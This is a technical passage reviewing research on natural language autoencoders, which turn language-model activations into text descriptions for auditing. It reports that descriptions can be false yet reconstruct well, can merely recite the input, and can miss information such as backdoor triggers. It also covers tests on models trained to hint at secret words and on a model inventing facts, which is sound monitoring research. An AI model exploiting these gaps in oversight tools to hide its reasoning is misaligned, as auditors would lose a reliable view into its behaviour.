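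The loss doesn't require the text to be true. Let $\pi$ be any one-to-one relabelling of descriptions, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. If the verbalizer writes $\pi(y)$ instead of $y$, and the reconstructor undoes the swap before reading, the error stays the same:

$$\|x - R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(y)))\|^2 = \|x - R(y)\|^2$$

Only the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it tie the words to their ordinary meanings. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports cases where reconstruction depends on wording that is false. Chalnev found that descriptions could pick out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), he took this mostly as a sign that the training loop was working, not that the descriptions were good.

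Researchers tested the role of the warm start directly on Qwen 2.5 7B. For one NLA they used ordinary summaries. For another they told Claude to write nonsense that was related to the text but entirely false. After training, they asked Claude to judge which claims were plausible:

| Warm start | Explained variance after warm start | Explained variance at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
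|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3 percent of the second NLA's claims were implausible, it reconstructed activations almost as well as the first. So high explained variance is almost no evidence that the text is true. The ordinary NLA's claims also became less plausible as its reconstructions improved.

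This experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe. The false summaries still stayed loosely on theme and nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Quoting the last word seems to matter most, because an NLA trained to write only the final passage, which describes the last token, still reached 0.67.

Reinforcement learning does remove text that is useless for reconstruction. When the same researchers ended every summary with the sentence "Carthage must be destroyed", it disappeared from the descriptions within the first eighth of training. The sentence wasted space because it was the same for every activation. A false statement can still be useful for reconstruction if it varies with the activation.

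The two larger studies disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims increased. Lek and colleagues also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between explained variance and an index that counts writing defects as well as false claims, so the correlations don't measure false claims alone. Neither team found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

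### Does the text only restate the input?

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the vector at one position almost always identifies the whole text up to that point. A verbalizer could therefore get its reward by repeating the input, but a reader who already has the text would learn nothing from that. The descriptions do sometimes quote whole sentences.

A description can support good reconstruction just by reciting the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It explained 64 percent of the variance, within the range of Anthropic's NLAs. They also built a verbalizer that takes the activations at 12 consecutive positions as input. Its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary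 verbalizer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for another kind of hidden channel by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts, and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so the information isn't hidden in the specific choice of words. These tests can't detect recitation, though, or false claims, which remain false when reworded or translated.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used versions of four open models that had been trained with other researchers' methods to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever writing it. They applied each original model's verbalizer to these versions without retraining it. On prompts that contained none of the three words, the description named the right word at 12 to 25 percent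 of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8 percent. The text was identical for all three versions, so the difference must have come from the activations. The secret word couldn't have come from the verbalizer's weights, because the verbalizer had never been trained on these versions.

Vector arithmetic can produce activations that have no source text for a description to restate. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined the activations of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions named the expected fourth word 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. Some of these answers could have come from association with the added word alone. But for analogies where descriptions of the added word's own activation never mentioned the answer,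 descriptions of the combined vector still named it 77 to 82 percent of the time.

NLAs can therefore report information that isn't written in the text. It is harder to show that the model itself had worked that information out. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the native language of an essay's author, the age group of a blogger, and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B did better reading NLA descriptions than reading the text. They call this latent knowledge. But the verbalizer is a full language model, and it could infer the author's native language from traces of style in the vector that the original model never used.

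The descriptions may also add little about why a model behaves as it does. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether an edited prompt would change the model's answer. Several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better for this than reading the transcript.

### Longer training can make audits worse

Bazzani and Mossing tracked a range of test scores through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, averaging over four training recipes with three seeds each. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving but the scores diverged.

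Descriptions continued to get better at revealing secret words and at naming concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. Scores fell for identifying the period of a book and for naming a plausible technique that the model used to solve a mathematics problem without writing out the steps. Scores stayed flat for guessing a blogger's age and for deciding whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

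The falling scores are probably due to the 150-token limit on these descriptions. With so little space, a remark about the solution method is left out if a quotation from the text reduces the error by more. The other scores may have stayed flat because activations contain little about how the model would have answered without the hint.

The training objective also ignores some true information altogether. Lek and colleagues show this with activations of length 1. If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the smallest possible expected error is

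$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. Without a description, the four directions average to zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and writing that description doesn't help the verbalizer.

### Fixes

Lek and colleagues replace the single prediction with a model of all the activations that fit a description. In their design, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy version of the activation, and must remove the noise. "Horizontal" now helps because it rules out "up" when the noisy vector lies between "up" and "right". On three open models, the descriptions became about as useful as those of ordinary NLAs, with a smaller increase in confabulation and fewer writing defects. The reward still doesn't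 depend on whether claims match the text, so false wording that helps reconstruction can survive.

An ordinary NLA reads one layer, but a secret word or an injected concept is sometimes easier to read from another layer. Bazzani and Mossing built a multilayer verbalizer that reads 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at the same position, while the reconstructor still predicts only layer 24. The multilayer verbalizer was more sensitive than the original to concepts in early layers and did about as well or better on the other tests. Adding a learned summary of the activations at earlier positions helped it identify the period of a book.

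They also added a reward for accuracy. A language model compares each description with the source text and with four sampled continuations, and gives it a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The new reward is

$$-\|x - R(y)\|^2 + \beta\,\frac{s - 5}{4}$$

where $\beta$ is small enough that the second term accounts for about half of the variation in reward. Fifty rounds of this at the end of training substantially increased the share of true claims. The only clear loss was some sensitivity to injected concepts.

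The verbalizer learned to be vague when it was trained with an accuracy reward throughout. For an announcement about Korean courses at Cornell, the ordinary description wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The vague verbalizer's description had fewer errors but also fewer facts, mentioning an "academic event or presentation" that was "likely" at a university.

With all three changes, the improved NLA beat the original on most tests. However, the accuracy reward's judge can check only claims about the text and its continuations. Claims about what the model is thinking, which matter most to an auditor, don't affect the reward. The reward can therefore make a description more trustworthy about the input without making its claims about the model any more trustworthy.

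### A sample, not a list

An SAE's encoder always returns the same list of features for the same vector. A verbalizer samples its description at random, so a second description of the same vector may mention different things. The description doesn't include how strongly each feature is active, and something it omits may still be in the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

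Repeated sampling helps with the first problem. If a single description mentions a feature with probability $q$, and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ descriptions mentions it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^K$$

A feature with a $q = 0.2$ chance of appearing in one sample has a 59 percent chance of appearing at least once in four samples, and an 83 percent chance in eight. A feature with $q = 0.01$ would need about 300 samples to reach 95 percent, and a feature that the verbalizer can't express never appears.

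False claims accumulate in the same way. To detect when Qwen3-8B invents facts, Bazzani and Mossing drew 48 descriptions of each suspicious passage and reported the share that indicated a fabrication. On honest transcripts, this share was about 1 percent. If they had instead flagged every passage with at least one such description, they would have wrongly flagged 38 percent of the passages in honest transcripts, assuming the errors were independent.

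That share shows how consistently the verbalizer makes a claim about the vector. It filters out details that the verbalizer makes up afresh each time, but not mistakes that it makes consistently. The NLA with the false warm start would presumably repeat many of its errors however often one sampled it. Checking a recurring claim takes a different method, such as changing the prompt or searching the training data.

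Sampling also multiplies the computation required. The verbalizers for open models write about 130 tokens per description, and Anthropic's write about 500, so taking several samples at every position of a long transcript is impractical. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple ranking of positions that uses only the structure of the conversation, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the reply. On three of their four datasets, reading the top 5 percent of positions kept about 96 percent of the success rate of reading them all. But they trained the ranking on descriptions already labelled as relevant to a known threat, so it helps less when someone doesn't yet know what they are looking for.
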